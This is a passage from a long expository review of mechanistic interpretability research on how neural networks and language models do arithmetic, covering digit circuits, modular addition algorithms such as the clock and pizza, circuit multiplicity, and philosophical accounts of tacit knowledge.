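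In 2025 the evidence for rotation was weakest in Llama3.1-8B, which was also the most accurate of the three models at addition. It got 98.0% of the 10,000 sums right, against 80.5% for GPT-J and 77.2% for Pythia-6.9B.

### One group of neurons for each digit

The experiments in *Modular Arithmetic* split the work by digit position. Apart from the tests of carrying, they used only sums without carries.

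The researchers looked for neurons whose activations depend mainly on the digits in one column. A neuron that behaves the same way on 157 + 431, 237 + 361 and 767 + 211 probably relates to the units column, since all three problems add 7 and 1 there. They grouped such neurons into units, tens and hundreds circuits, then replaced one circuit's activations at a time with those from another problem. In one case, they ran the model on 347 + 231 = 578 but gave the units circuit its activations from 261 + 512 = 773. As expected, the model answered 573, with only the last digit changed.

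The swaps didn't always work as cleanly. In Llama 3 8B, swapping the hundreds circuit gave the intended mixed answer 68.5% of the time, the units circuit 51% and the tens circuit 33%. In the 70-billion-parameter version, the rates ranged from 15% to 33.5%. When a swap failed, the other digits mostly stayed the same, which is the main evidence that the circuits are separate. The circuits are also very large. In Llama 3 8B, about 60% of the MLP neurons in each layer studied belonged to one of them, so "circuit" here refers more to a broad tendency across a layer than to a small device.

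That Llama treats digits separately is somewhat surprising, because it receives 347 as a single token with no visible digits. Google's Gemma 2 9B receives numbers digit by digit and only has to output the next digit. In Gemma, the researchers found a large circuit for the hundreds, a smaller and shorter one for the tens and none for the units, which fits earlier evidence that models reading numbers this way look only one digit ahead.

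### Six months after August

The clearest account so far of how a large model adds comes from questions about months, weekdays and hours, such as which month is six months after August. Earlier research had found that language models arrange these cycles internally in circles, with December next to January. Nanda and colleagues' findings in a small transformer suggest that a model would answer the August question by rotating six steps round the circle of months.

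Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found how Llama-3.1-8B works out which month is six months after August. It treats August as 8, computes 6 + 8 = 14 as it would any other sum, and then converts 14 into February.

The model's mistakes had already suggested this. The researchers asked it to add 1 to 24 months to each month of the year. When the starting month's number plus the number of months added was 12 or less, so the answer fell in the same year, the model was always right. It was right 68% of the time for sums from 13 to 24, and 31% for larger sums. If the model were moving around a circle of months, four months after November would be no harder than four months after January.

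The researchers easily found the circle of months at the position of the word "August". But at the final position, where the model produces its answer, they could not reliably find a circle for the output month until layers 22 to 25, and the answer had already begun to appear at layer 18.

#### Finding the step

To see what happens at layer 18, Feucht and colleagues used distributed alignment search. This method looks for a small set of directions in the activations that carry one piece of information, such as the starting month. If h is the list of activations in the run that the researchers want to change, s is the list from another run, and the columns of a matrix R are the chosen directions, the patch is

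new h = h + R(Rᵀs − Rᵀh)

The term in brackets is the difference between the two runs along those directions, so the patch changes h only along them. Training adjusts R until patches have the predicted effect. For example, patching the starting month, October, from the prompt "six months after October" into the prompt "two months after April" should make the model answer December. Eight directions out of 4,096 were enough for months.

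Just before the MLP in layer 18, the researchers could swap the starting point or the offset separately, with 93% to 99% success on months, weekdays and hours. Just after it, swapping the starting month mostly stopped working, but they could swap the answer. Much of the combining of starting point and offset therefore happens in this MLP. Although the researchers trained their search separately for each task, it also selected layer 18 for ordinary addition.

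#### Moving sums between tasks

If the model handles "six months after August" as 6 + 8, its activations at layer 18 should be interchangeable with those for the prompt "6+8=". Feucht and colleagues tested this in both directions.

Researchers first moved activations from sums into questions about months. With the activations from "6+8=" in place, the model should answer February, the 14th month counting from January. It gave the predicted month about as often as it answered ordinary month questions correctly. For weekdays and hours, the success rate was at least 40%. The model converted the 14 into a month even though none of the month questions in these runs called for February.

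The researchers also patched activations in the opposite direction, from months questions into unrelated sums. "Six months after August" should then make the model output 14. The model output the predicted sum in over 60% of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high, and it never output a month. Questions with sums of 3 and 15 both have the answer March, but after patching the model output 3 for one and 15 for the other, so at this stage it had not yet reduced the sum to a month.

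If the model uses circles, that would explain the answers that were 100 too high, such as 114 instead of 14. The periods that Feucht and colleagues found all divide 100, so 14 and 114 have the same position on every circle. The hundreds digit is never needed to answer questions about months, and the activations probably don't contain it.

This experiment also distinguished errors in addition from errors in converting a total into a month. For example, the model didn't identify June as the month 20 months after October. For months questions that it got wrong, patching into a sum still produced the correct total, which is 30 in this example, in 63% of the interventions. In those cases, the model had added correctly but failed to turn the total into the right month, which its answers alone wouldn't reveal.

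Yet the model is poor at explicit modular arithmetic. Feucht and colleagues gave it 1,000 prompts that asked for (a + b) mod k, with a and b up to 200 and k from 2 to 100, and it did badly for most values of k, including 7, 12 and 24. It also did worse on these prompts than on questions about weekdays, months and hours whose sums covered the same range. The model can say which month comes six months after August, but it evidently lacks a general procedure for remainders. Feucht and colleagues did not investigate how it gets from 14 to February, so it is unclear whether it subtracts 12 or uses something closer to a learned association between numbers and months.

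#### Twenty-eight neurons

The researchers then looked for the neurons that do the adding. They picked out the neurons in the layer 18 MLP that write mainly into the directions they had found for the answer to ordinary sums. There were 28, about 0.2% of the layer. The neurons that matter for months and weekdays all belong to this group, and so do all but one of those for hours. The effect of removing them, or of removing every other neuron in that MLP, was as follows (accuracy in %, with offsets of up to one full cycle for the first three tasks):

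| Task | Intact model | 28 neurons off | Only the 28 on in layer 18 | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 91.8 | 40.8 | 89.8 | 14.3 |
| Months | 81.3 | 36.8 | 77.8 | 8.3 |
| Hours | 93.1 | 50.7 | 80.6 | 4.2 |
| Addition up to 100 + 100 | 94.6 | 24.1 | 86.4 | 0.5 |

These neurons account for most of the layer's contribution, but without them the model still answers far more questions correctly than it would by guessing, so other layers must also contribute.

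The 28 neurons fall into groups with periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Each neuron's activity repeats with its period, and the neuron writes to the circle of that period. It is easier to see how these neurons combine the two numbers than it is in GPT-J, because Llama's MLPs have a built-in multiplication. Each neuron computes two weighted sums of its input, passes one of them through a curve similar to ReLU, and multiplies the results. In one neuron of period 5, one factor responds when the starting hour is a multiple of five, such as 15:00, and the other responds when the offset is one more than a multiple of five, such as six or eleven hours. Their product depends on both conditions together. In about 17 of the 28 neurons, each factor depends mainly on one of the two inputs. On ordinary sums, each factor depends on both.

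On each circle, a neuron adds an arrow in a fixed direction whose length depends on the neuron's activity. For "four hours after 18:00", the arrows on the circle of period 5 add up to an arrow pointing roughly at the position for 2, the remainder when 22 is divided by 5. The same happens on the other circles. When the researchers switched off only the two neurons for odd and even, the model's predictions spread from the right answer to its neighbours, which is consistent with the angles in the table for 36 + 59.

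Feucht and colleagues also tested the circles by steering the model. They trained probes to read the circles from ordinary sums, then used the probes to change the model's internal sum in questions about dates and times. For example, changing the total for "four months after March" from 7 to 6 should change the answer from July to June. On average this worked across all the tasks, but only when they made the change ten times as strong as the original signal. It also largely failed on some individual prompts, including "three months after January". Later layers evidently rely on more than the circles at layer 18.

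The results are least clear for weekdays. In the patching experiments the model seemed to represent Monday as 5, but steering worked best with Saturday as 0. Feucht and colleagues say they don't understand how the model numbers the days. They studied only one model, and only questions about counting forwards.

### Algorithm or shortcuts

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* argues that language models don't use algorithms for arithmetic, but Kantamneni and Tegmark say that models trained on general text learn "complex mathematical algorithms". *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) presents both views and considers the question open.

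Much of the disagreement is about how to describe the same neurons. If a neuron is active whenever the result leaves a remainder of 4 after division by 5, Nikankin and colleagues would count it as a heuristic, while on the trigonometric account it is one of the neurons that read from or write to the circle of period 5. *Modular Arithmetic* makes a similar connection for digits. The researchers found a neuron for results from 900 to 999 among the strongest in the hundreds circuit, and one for even results among the strongest in the units circuit. They suggest that such rules may be fragments of the digit circuits, though they looked at only a small sample. The two pathways in Claude 3.5 Haiku also resemble the longer and shorter periods, since one gives the size of the answer and the other its last digit.

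The removal experiments don't settle whether the models use an algorithm either. In Nikankin and colleagues' study, switching off one type of rule weakens the models without disabling them, but not every algorithm fails when a part is removed. Addition on several circles would also degrade gradually, because each circle only sharpens the answer. The small network from the previous section works by something like a majority vote among neurons, yet its behaviour follows a formula.

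The formula for that network covers every possible input and closely predicts its logits. Nobody has shown this for a large language model. All of the studies use small numbers, mostly ones that fit in a single token, and the models make more mistakes as the numbers grow. If an algorithm has to work for numbers of any size, as column addition does, Nikankin and colleagues are right that these models haven't been shown to have one.

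On a less demanding definition, an algorithm is a series of steps in which later steps use the results of earlier ones. Feucht and colleagues' patching is strong evidence that Llama has an algorithm in this sense. Llama computes a total, and the next step treats it the same way whether it came from a question about months or a plain sum. If Llama had only a loose collection of rules linking particular questions to particular months, we would not expect the activations for "6+8=" to produce February. On this definition, the rules of thumb are a fair description of how the individual neurons carry out the first step.

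The helix works well for addition, but for integer division, multiplication by 1.5 and solving x − a = 0, it explained less than a standard statistical summary with the same number of dimensions. A single method may therefore not extend to the rest of arithmetic. Nikankin and colleagues likewise found that roughly 45% of the important neurons for each operation were specific to that operation.

The two mechanisms also differ in how they handle carrying. A rough estimate of 36 + 59 includes the carry without an extra step, while separate circuits for each digit need something else to supply it. Claude 3.5 Haiku may add differently from Llama, or Llama may also have a pathway for rough size that the digit experiments were unlikely to reveal because most of them avoided carries.

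## When a recovered description is the model's own method

Two descriptions of a network can both predict its answers but differ on how it computes them, as the dispute over addition in GPT-J and Llama showed. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the model's activations, layer by layer. To describe the model's own method, an explanation must be explanatorily faithful. Researchers have several kinds of evidence for this, some much harder to obtain than others.

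### From matching answers to replacing the network

The easiest check is whether the description gives the same outputs as the model. The check is stricter if the description must also predict the model's mistakes and its scores for wrong answers. But there are usually many different descriptions that pass. For example, XOR takes two inputs and gives 1 when exactly one of them is 1. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) counts 56 different formulas that compute XOR from AND, OR and NOT in at most three levels of nesting.

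Researchers can test a description by checking whether the network's activations contain the information it relies on. If a network supposedly works out the last digit of a sum separately, a probe should be able to read that digit from the activations before the answer appears. If every probe fails, that counts against the description, although the network may store the digit in a form the probes are too simple to read. A successful probe shows only that the information is present. For instance, researchers can sometimes read a carry from a language model's activations but can't control the answer by changing it.

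Causal interventions can rule out the possibility that a description captures only information that the network holds but doesn't use. They are most convincing when the predicted result would be surprising under any other explanation. For example, when Feucht and colleagues transferred the activations for "6+8=" into a question about months, the model answered February, which few rival descriptions would predict. But interventions can also push a network into states that it never reaches by itself. When Feucht and colleagues steered Llama's internal circles, they had to make the change ten times as strong as the original signal, so the steering results are weaker evidence about how the model normally works than the transfers are.

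A description can pass all these checks and still leave out half of what the network does. A complete description has to account for every part of the network that affects the output and justify ignoring the rest. Méloux and colleagues point out that causal abstraction, a formal theory of when a simple model correctly describes a complex one, requires this, while the usual scores for interventions do not. Nanda and colleagues came close to a complete description of their small transformer, where the five cosines explained 95% of the variance in the logits and removing the other frequencies did not hurt performance. The 28 neurons in Llama's layer 18 are far from a complete description, since the model still gets about a quarter of its sums right without them.

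The strictest standard is that the description works without the network. Researchers can meet it by writing the algorithm as a program. A program specifies every step, and anyone can run it on new inputs. *Opening the AI black box* (2024) applies mechanistic interpretability to program synthesis, the automatic writing of programs. However, a program that gives the right answers may use a different method from the network's, so researchers still need evidence from inside the network.

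Another way is to use the description in a mathematical proof about the network. In the method described in *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), researchers write a verifier, a program that takes the network's weights and the explanation and returns a guaranteed minimum for the network's accuracy. Without an explanation, the obvious way to get such a guarantee is to run the network on every input. If the network has to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63, that means 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, inputs. An explanation can let the verifier handle large classes of inputs at once. If the explanation is poor, the guarantee is still true but much weaker, so the strength of the guarantee measures how good the explanation is.

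*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) found preliminary evidence that understanding a model's mechanism shortens the proof of its performance. It studied small transformers that pick out the largest of several numbers. The main obstacle was "structureless errors," small leftovers in the weights that follow no pattern the explanation covers. A proof has to assume the worst case for each leftover, and these add up. The transformers had a single attention layer and no MLP, so the method is a long way from covering a language model.

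### The clock and the pizza

Modular addition shows how easily a wrong description can look right. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues trained one-layer transformers to add modulo 59. Some had ordinary attention, while in others the researchers fixed attention at constant proportions, so it could only add the lists for a and b together. Both kinds learned the task and placed the numbers on circles, but they used different algorithms. The networks with ordinary attention used the Fourier multiplication algorithm, which the researchers call the clock, and the others used a method they call the pizza.

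#### Deriving the pizza formula

The pizza method starts from the midpoint between the positions of a and b on a circle. Its coordinates are

x = ½(cos(wa) + cos(wb)) = cos(w(a−b)/2) · cos(w(a+b)/2)

y = ½(sin(wa) + sin(wb)) = cos(w(a−b)/2) · sin(w(a+b)/2)

The midpoint therefore lies on a line through the centre whose angle depends only on a + b, so all pairs with the same answer share a line. The points closest to each line form two opposite slices of the disc, hence the name.

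The network has to work out which pair of slices the midpoint is in. The factor cos(w(a−b)/2) can be negative, which puts the midpoint on the opposite side of the centre. Taking absolute values removes this ambiguity:

|x| − |y| = |cos(w(a−b)/2)| · (|cos(w(a+b)/2)| − |sin(w(a+b)/2)|)

For any angle t, |cos t| − |sin t| is within 0.17 of cos(2t). So

|x| − |y| ≈ |cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b))

Doing the same with the axes turned by 45 degrees gives the matching expression with sin(w(a+b)). The output weights multiply these two results by cos(wc) and sin(wc) and add them, which gives candidate c the score

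|cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b−c))

The clock's score is cos(w(a+b−c)), without the pizza's factor of |cos(w(a−b)/2)| in front. The clock has to multiply a cosine of a by a cosine of b, which attention helps it do. The pizza needs only absolute values, and two ReLU neurons can compute one, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The trained networks used a more complicated version of this approximation, but the factor appears in any version that starts by adding the two positions. He and colleagues' networks without attention had the same factor, squared.

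An ordinary clock face, with modulus 12 and one step equal to 30 degrees, shows what the factor does:

| Sum | Answer | Clock's score for the answer | Pizza's score for the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 + 7 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| 5 + 8 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| 4 + 9 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.26 |
| 1 + 7 | 8 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The numbers 1 and 7 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre of the circle. The midpoint of 2 and 8 is also the centre, although 1 + 7 is 8 and 2 + 8 is 10. A pizza network with only this circle would give the same answer to both sums.

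#### Measurements that separate them

Zhong and colleagues measure this difference with a quantity called distance irrelevance. They take the right answer's logit for every pair of inputs, calculate how much it varies among pairs with the same a − b, and divide this by how much it varies among all pairs. The result is close to 0 if the logit depends only on a − b, as in the pizza algorithm. It was 0.17 for a network with constant attention and 0.85 for one with ordinary attention.

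Their other measure, gradient symmetricity, compares how a logit responds to small changes in a's list and in b's list. A pizza network uses only the sum of the two lists, so the same small change has the same effect in either one. In a clock network, the effect of changing a's list depends on b. On a scale where 100% means identical responses, the network with constant attention scored 99.4% and the one with ordinary attention scored 33.4%. Zhong and colleagues use low distance irrelevance to identify a pizza and high gradient symmetricity to rule out a clock.

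The researchers also removed all but one circle from each network's embedding. With one circle, the constant-attention network got 32.8% of pairs right and failed completely at certain differences between a and b, as the formula predicts. With three circles it got 91.4% right, because numbers that are opposite each other on one circle are not opposite on another. The ordinary network's accuracy did not depend on the difference between a and b.

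A formula's fit to the logits is much less informative. On a single circle of the constant-attention network, the pizza formula explained over 99% of the variance in the logits, but the clock formula also explained about 75%. A researcher who had only thought of the clock might have accepted that as a reasonable fit. Over a full turn, |cos| averages 2/π and cos² averages ½, so the squared correlation between the two formulas' scores is (2/π)² ÷ ½ = 8/π², or about 0.81. Each formula therefore explains about 81% of the other's variance, and a good fit alone cannot distinguish them. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) combined a fit of the logits with other checks, such as which input frequencies their networks used, and concluded that the networks had learned the Fourier algorithm and not the pizza.

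The 81% figure also helps interpret the earlier results. The 95% in Nanda and colleagues' main network is more than the pizza method alone would give. The 64% in their network trained on 80% of the pairs is below 81%, so on that evidence alone the network could be using either method or something else.

Zhong and colleagues then varied how much of the learned attention each network could use. Networks with little attention mostly learned the pizza method, and those with more switched to the clock method. Wider networks needed more attention before they switched. Some networks may combine both methods by using different circles for each. Many networks used neither method. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that learned the task perfectly had embeddings that passed the researchers' strict test for circles, as did between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers. The clock method therefore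 correctly describes certain networks, but not how transformers do modular addition in general.

### Cosets and the search for one universal algorithm

The universality hypothesis is that networks trained on similar tasks learn similar features and circuits. If so, an algorithm found in one network is good evidence about others. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) tested this in *A Toy Model of Universality* using groups, which are sets of operations that can be combined and undone. Examples include addition modulo 113 and the 120 ways of rearranging five objects. They trained each network to take two elements of a group and output their combination.

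Chughtai and colleagues proposed a single algorithm that networks could use to combine elements of any finite group. It uses representations, which assign a matrix to each element so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined element. The network looks up the matrices for a and b and multiplies them. It then scores each candidate c by multiplying the result by the matrix that undoes c and adding up the diagonal. The score is highest when that matrix cancels the product of the first two, which happens when c is the right answer. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the score is 2cos(w(a+b−c)), so the Fourier algorithm is a special case.

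In a network trained on rearrangements of five objects, two representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits. Using only that part lowered the loss by 70%, and removing the other 15% left it unchanged. But networks that started from different random weights learned different representations, and in a different order. The researchers concluded that weak universality holds, meaning that networks learn circuits from the same family, but that strong universality, meaning that they learn the same circuits, does not.

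In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) recreated this set-up for rearrangements of five and six objects and found a different algorithm. Nearly every neuron's input took only a few distinct values, and these corresponded to cosets. A subgroup, which is a smaller group inside a group, divides the whole group into equal-sized blocks called cosets. In addition modulo 6, for example, the subgroup {0, 3} has the cosets {0, 3}, {1, 4} and {2, 5}. Among rearrangements of five objects, one coset contains all those that move the object in place 5 to place 1.

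A pair of neurons can test whether a combined rearrangement belongs to that coset. Suppose the first rearrangement moves the object in place 5 to place j, and the second moves the object in place k to place 1. Together they move the object from place 5 to place 1 only if j equals k. The network assigns the numbers 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 to the five possible values of k, and assigns the same numbers with opposite signs to the corresponding values of j. The two numbers add up to zero exactly when j equals k. One neuron is active when the sum is positive and the other when it is negative, so both are inactive only when the object ends up in place 1. There are 25 combinations of a starting place and a final place, and knowing which of them hold identifies the rearrangement.

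Some of Chughtai and colleagues' evidence fits this account equally well. They found two representations. Any quantity that depends only on where a rearrangement sends one object can be built, apart from a constant, from the matrix entries of the first, called the standard representation. The second records whether a rearrangement takes an even or odd number of swaps, and Stander and colleagues found neurons that track this too. Both algorithms would therefore produce weights that match the two representations. The accounts differ over whether the neurons multiply matrices, as Chughtai and colleagues proposed, or compare places, as Stander and colleagues did. Stander and colleagues wrote that working out why the two teams disagreed took extensive effort, even though the network was small and mathematicians understand the task completely.

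McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the clock, pizza and coset circuits are versions of one algorithm. They start from the Chinese remainder theorem. For example, if a number below 15 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and a remainder of 3 when divided by 5, it must be 8. Neurons that each test for one coset could find an answer modulo 15 this way.

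A prime modulus such as 113 has no cosets of this sort, so McCracken and colleagues introduce approximate cosets, sets of numbers that lie close together on a neuron's circle. In Nanda and colleagues' network, the nearest neighbours of 50 are 42 and 58 at frequency 14, and 8 and 92 at frequency 35. A neuron at either frequency is active for 50 and some of its neighbours, and since the neighbours differ, the frequencies together single out 50. McCracken and colleagues found in their experiments that neurons follow simple waves, and they prove that if neurons do so, those in the first layer are active only on approximate cosets.

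They also prove how many frequencies a network needs. Suppose m randomly chosen frequencies count equally. With a probability of at least ρ, the right answer beats every other by more than δm if

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

where n is the modulus. For ρ = 0.9 and δ = 0.1, six frequencies are enough for a modulus of 113 and 13 for a modulus of one million. This fits the small number of frequencies in trained transformers, such as the five that Nanda and colleagues found.

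The clock and the pizza still differ under the unifying account. McCracken and colleagues compare them to two programs that carry out the same search with different data structures. The comparison is fair for describing what trained networks have in common. It is less useful for predicting which sums a network is likely to get wrong, because the pizza has trouble with numbers on opposite sides of a circle and the clock does not. The researchers present the extension to groups other than modular addition as a hypothesis for others to test.

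Researchers may also miss a simple pattern because of how they look for it. Earlier work found that networks that multiply modulo a prime use all frequencies, without the sparse structure found in networks that add. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to the order in which researchers listed the numbers. Modulo 7, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3, and multiplying two of them means adding their exponents. Since 2 is 3² and 4 is 3⁴, their product is 3⁶, which is 1 modulo 7. If the numbers are listed by exponent, multiplication becomes addition, and the network no longer appears to use a different algorithm from networks that add.

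### Several circuits for one behaviour

Some researchers question whether a network has a single correct description. Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR. The network was small enough for them to test every possible circuit by deleting the rest of the network. They found 85 circuits that gave perfect answers. On average, each circuit had about 536 consistent interpretations of its neurons as logic gates, for a total of more than 45,000 descriptions.

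The researchers also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two of the 56 formulas for XOR and searching for neurons that behaved like the formulas' intermediate steps under interventions. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each formula. When they widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one interpretation.

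These networks are tiny, and XOR has only four possible inputs, so there are few chances to catch a wrong description. The number of valid interpretations fell as networks had to learn more logic gates at once, up to four gates, which suggests that spare capacity is partly responsible. But Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, and they argue that anyone who expects the problem to vanish in large models has to show why.

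Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for the same effect in GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. The task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name. They trained a search to select a circuit, a small set of connections that performs the task when all other connections are set to zero. They then repeated the search with a penalty for choosing the same connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, about 4% of the total each, and shared only 96. Both always preferred the right name. They also found a circuit with only three connections, and when they excluded any one of these, the search still found a good alternative.

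Chen and colleagues conclude that circuit discovery finds real mechanisms, but that each is only one of many for the task. Their figures also suggest that a circuit that works alone may reveal little about how the intact model does the task. When they removed the first circuit from GPT-2, accuracy fell to 46%, roughly the level of guessing between the two names, even though the remaining network still contained 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 connections. The second circuit works when everything else is switched off, but evidently it can't do the task inside the network once the first is gone. Either the 96 connections it shares with the first are essential to both circuits, or the rest of the network interferes.

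Ayonrinde and Jaburi would exclude circuits that work only in isolation because they hold that a network has one ideal explanation, the computations it actually performs. Deleting most of a network usually changes the activations in what is left, so these circuits would not match those computations. This standard is less helpful with the 159 matches in the XOR network, which Méloux and colleagues found by intervening on the whole network. Méloux and colleagues consider choosing the smallest circuit but doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject an explanation. They are more hopeful about criteria that account for all of a network's internal states, as causal abstraction does, or that combine several kinds of test.

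Researchers can also accept that there are many explanations. Méloux and colleagues note that physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that start from different basic quantities but make the same predictions. If an explanation only has to help people predict or control a network, the practical standard Sharkey and colleagues set, several can be good enough. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* goes further, arguing that language models normally produce their outputs through coalitions of parallel mechanisms, none of which is indispensable. If so, a search for the smallest circuit that can do a task will leave out much of what the model does.

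### How much an attribution graph can establish

Lindsey and colleagues used an attribution graph, a map of the model's features, to work out how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They derive these graphs from a "replacement model" that, in their words, "incompletely and imperfectly captures the original". They therefore add error nodes, which stand for whatever the features fail to reproduce on that prompt. Nobody can interpret the error nodes, but their size shows how much the explanation is missing. Because these nodes fill the gap by design, a match between the graph's output and Claude's is not evidence that the graph is right.

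The replacement covers only the MLPs. The researchers copy the attention patterns from the real model and treat them as fixed, so a graph can show that information moved from one token to another but not why attention moved it. They say the graphs capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms, even on the quarter of prompts that gave them "satisfying insight". They chose the published examples from those prompts and call them a biased sample.

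Lindsey and colleagues test their graphs by changing features in the real model, but some of these tests cannot fail. Their method holds the activations at the altered values up to a chosen layer, so the direct effects before that layer always agree with the graph. After that layer, mechanisms missing from the graph can overwhelm the predicted effect, or a chain of several steps in the graph may not exist in Claude. The researchers therefore give most weight to changes in the model's actual output. The swap that changed a predicted year from 1995 to 1998 was such a test, but it supports only the step they altered.

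### What knowing the algorithm can mean

Researchers can reasonably claim to know a network's algorithm if their description names its intermediate steps and predicts the effects of changing those steps better than known rival descriptions do. They should also state which inputs the claim covers and how much of the computation it leaves out. For Nanda and colleagues' transformer, the claim covers every possible input and most of the network. For Llama, it covers how the model computes a total such as 14 in questions with small numbers, but not how the model turns 14 into February. For Claude, it covers two parallel routes in the examples that the researchers traced.

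Two descriptions of a model's method can both be correct if they cover the same computation at different levels of detail, as the circles and the single-neuron rules in Llama may do. They are incompatible if they predict different results for some input or intervention, as the clock and pizza algorithms do for numbers on opposite sides of a circle. If several incompatible descriptions pass every available test, researchers know only what those descriptions have in common.

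## Whether the model knows the rule that researchers state

Suppose Nanda and colleagues are right about their small transformer, and it does add modulo 113 by rotating positions on five circles. People who say that the transformer therefore knows this rule could mean any of three things:

- The network conforms to the rule, so its outputs are the ones the rule gives.
- The network tacitly knows the rule, so something inside it corresponds to the rule and guides its outputs.
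- The network knows that the rule holds, as a fact it could state or reason from.

The fact that a system's behavior fits a rule shows little about what happens inside the system. Planets follow Kepler's laws without knowing them, and one system's behavior can fit several rules at once. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, imagines a network that sorts pictures of cats and dogs correctly. Its answers fit both the rule that animals with pointy ears are cats and the rule that animals with slitted pupils are cats. A picture of a pointy-eared dog with round pupils could show which rule fits better, but not what inside the network produces the answers.

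People can have tacit knowledge of a rule without knowing that the rule holds. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge of Language* gives the example of Ruth, an English speaker who can tell you that Chicago is the largest city in Illinois. She may also have tacit knowledge of a theory of what English sentences mean, but she can't state that theory or even think about it.

### Fodor's argument

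The philosopher Jerry Fodor gave a classic argument for tacit knowledge in *The Appeal to Tacit Knowledge in Psychological Explanation* (1968). One of his examples is tying shoelaces, which most adults do well and explain badly. The argument runs as follows:

1. An organism knows how to do something, X, but cannot explain how to do it.
2. Some sequence of operations, S, is an answer to the question "How do you do X?"
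3. An optimal simulation of the organism's behaviour does X by running through S.
4. Therefore the organism tacitly knows the answer to the question, and S states what it knows.

Premise 3 is about a simulation, so Fodor needs a further step to reach a conclusion about the organism. He reasons that like effects have like causes, so if a machine that runs through S behaves just as the organism does, the organism probably runs through S too. But very different procedures can have the same effects. The clock and pizza networks both add modulo 59, and nobody could tell from their correct answers which method each one uses. Budding recounts that the philosopher W. V. Quine raised this problem about grammar in 1970. If speakers don't explicitly represent any set of rules, and more than one set fits their behaviour equally well, what makes one of those sets the one that guides them?

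Researchers can avoid this problem with neural networks by examining and intervening on their internal computations. They can then replace premise 3 with the stronger claim that the network itself runs through S.

Even so, it's debatable whether a system that runs through S knows S. A stomach digests food in a sequence of chemical steps that a physiologist could write down, but nobody thinks the stomach knows chemistry. Fodor can reply that the stomach fails premise 1 because it digests without knowing how. The argument then depends on what counts as know-how. If reliable performance is enough, stomachs and clocks may have it. If know-how also requires noticing and correcting one's mistakes, as Ryle thought, it is unclear whether an adding network satisfies premise 1.

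### States that are cut off from beliefs

Stich (1978), in *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, objects to treating stored rules like ordinary beliefs. He uses the term "subdoxastic" for psychological states that help to cause beliefs but aren't beliefs themselves. In one example, an experimenter shows a person's two eyes the same pattern of random dots, except that a section of one eye's pattern is shifted sideways. The person sees that section floating in front of or behind the rest, and believes that it looks that way, but can't say why. Some state in the visual system must have registered the shift.

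Stich argues that beliefs have two features that such states lack. People can normally report their beliefs and become conscious of them. Beliefs are also inferentially integrated, meaning that almost any belief can combine with others to produce a new one. Stich's example is a grammatical rule, r, that your brain uses to process language. Suppose you come to believe that if r is true, then Chomsky is seriously mistaken. If you also believe r, you will probably conclude that he is. If your brain merely uses r, you won't, because the stored rule is available for little besides processing sentences.

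The philosopher Gilbert Harman had argued that seeing involves inference from the stimulation of the retina onward, and that the states involved must therefore be beliefs. Stich accepts that there may be inference at these early stages but denies that only beliefs can take part in it. He thinks the dispute is more than verbal, because if psychologists called all these states beliefs, they would need a new word for the ones that people can report and reason from freely.

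Under Stich's distinction, the total that Llama computes is closer to a belief than the rule that produces it. Llama can use the same internal total for both plain sums and questions about months, although this is still far from the integration of a belief. The rule is much more isolated. If a prompt told Llama that some textbook is wrong if Llama adds using circles, nothing that Feucht and colleagues found suggests that the circles in layer 18 would lead it to conclude that the textbook is wrong. A sentence in the prompt saying that Llama adds using circles could easily lead it to that conclusion.

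Stich's objection therefore counts against saying that such a model knows that its rule holds, but an internal structure corresponding to the rule could still guide the model's answers. Budding acknowledges that philosophers disagree about whether to call this structure "knowledge", partly because people can tacitly know a rule without having the concepts needed to state it. She sets that dispute aside and uses the term for its role in explaining behaviour.

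### Davies's conditions

The philosopher Martin Davies proposed conditions for tacit knowledge in 1990 that rule out mere conformity without requiring an explicitly stored rule. Budding explains them with a toy network that completes sentences about tourist attractions with "Paris" or "Berlin":

- Semantic description: the inputs and outputs stand for something, as sentences about the Eiffel Tower do.
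- Causal systematicity: inputs and outputs that share a pattern of meaning go through a shared mechanism. For example, one mechanism handles every sentence that asks where the Eiffel Tower is.
- Syntactic structure: inputs with a shared meaning also share a physical property that makes the network send them through that mechanism. "Syntactic" has nothing to do with grammar here.

Causal systematicity is the main condition, and Budding can use it to answer Quine. A network that memorised each sentence separately gives the same answers as one with a shared mechanism, but interventions affect the two differently. Changing the shared mechanism should change every answer about the Eiffel Tower, while changing one memorised sentence should change only one answer.

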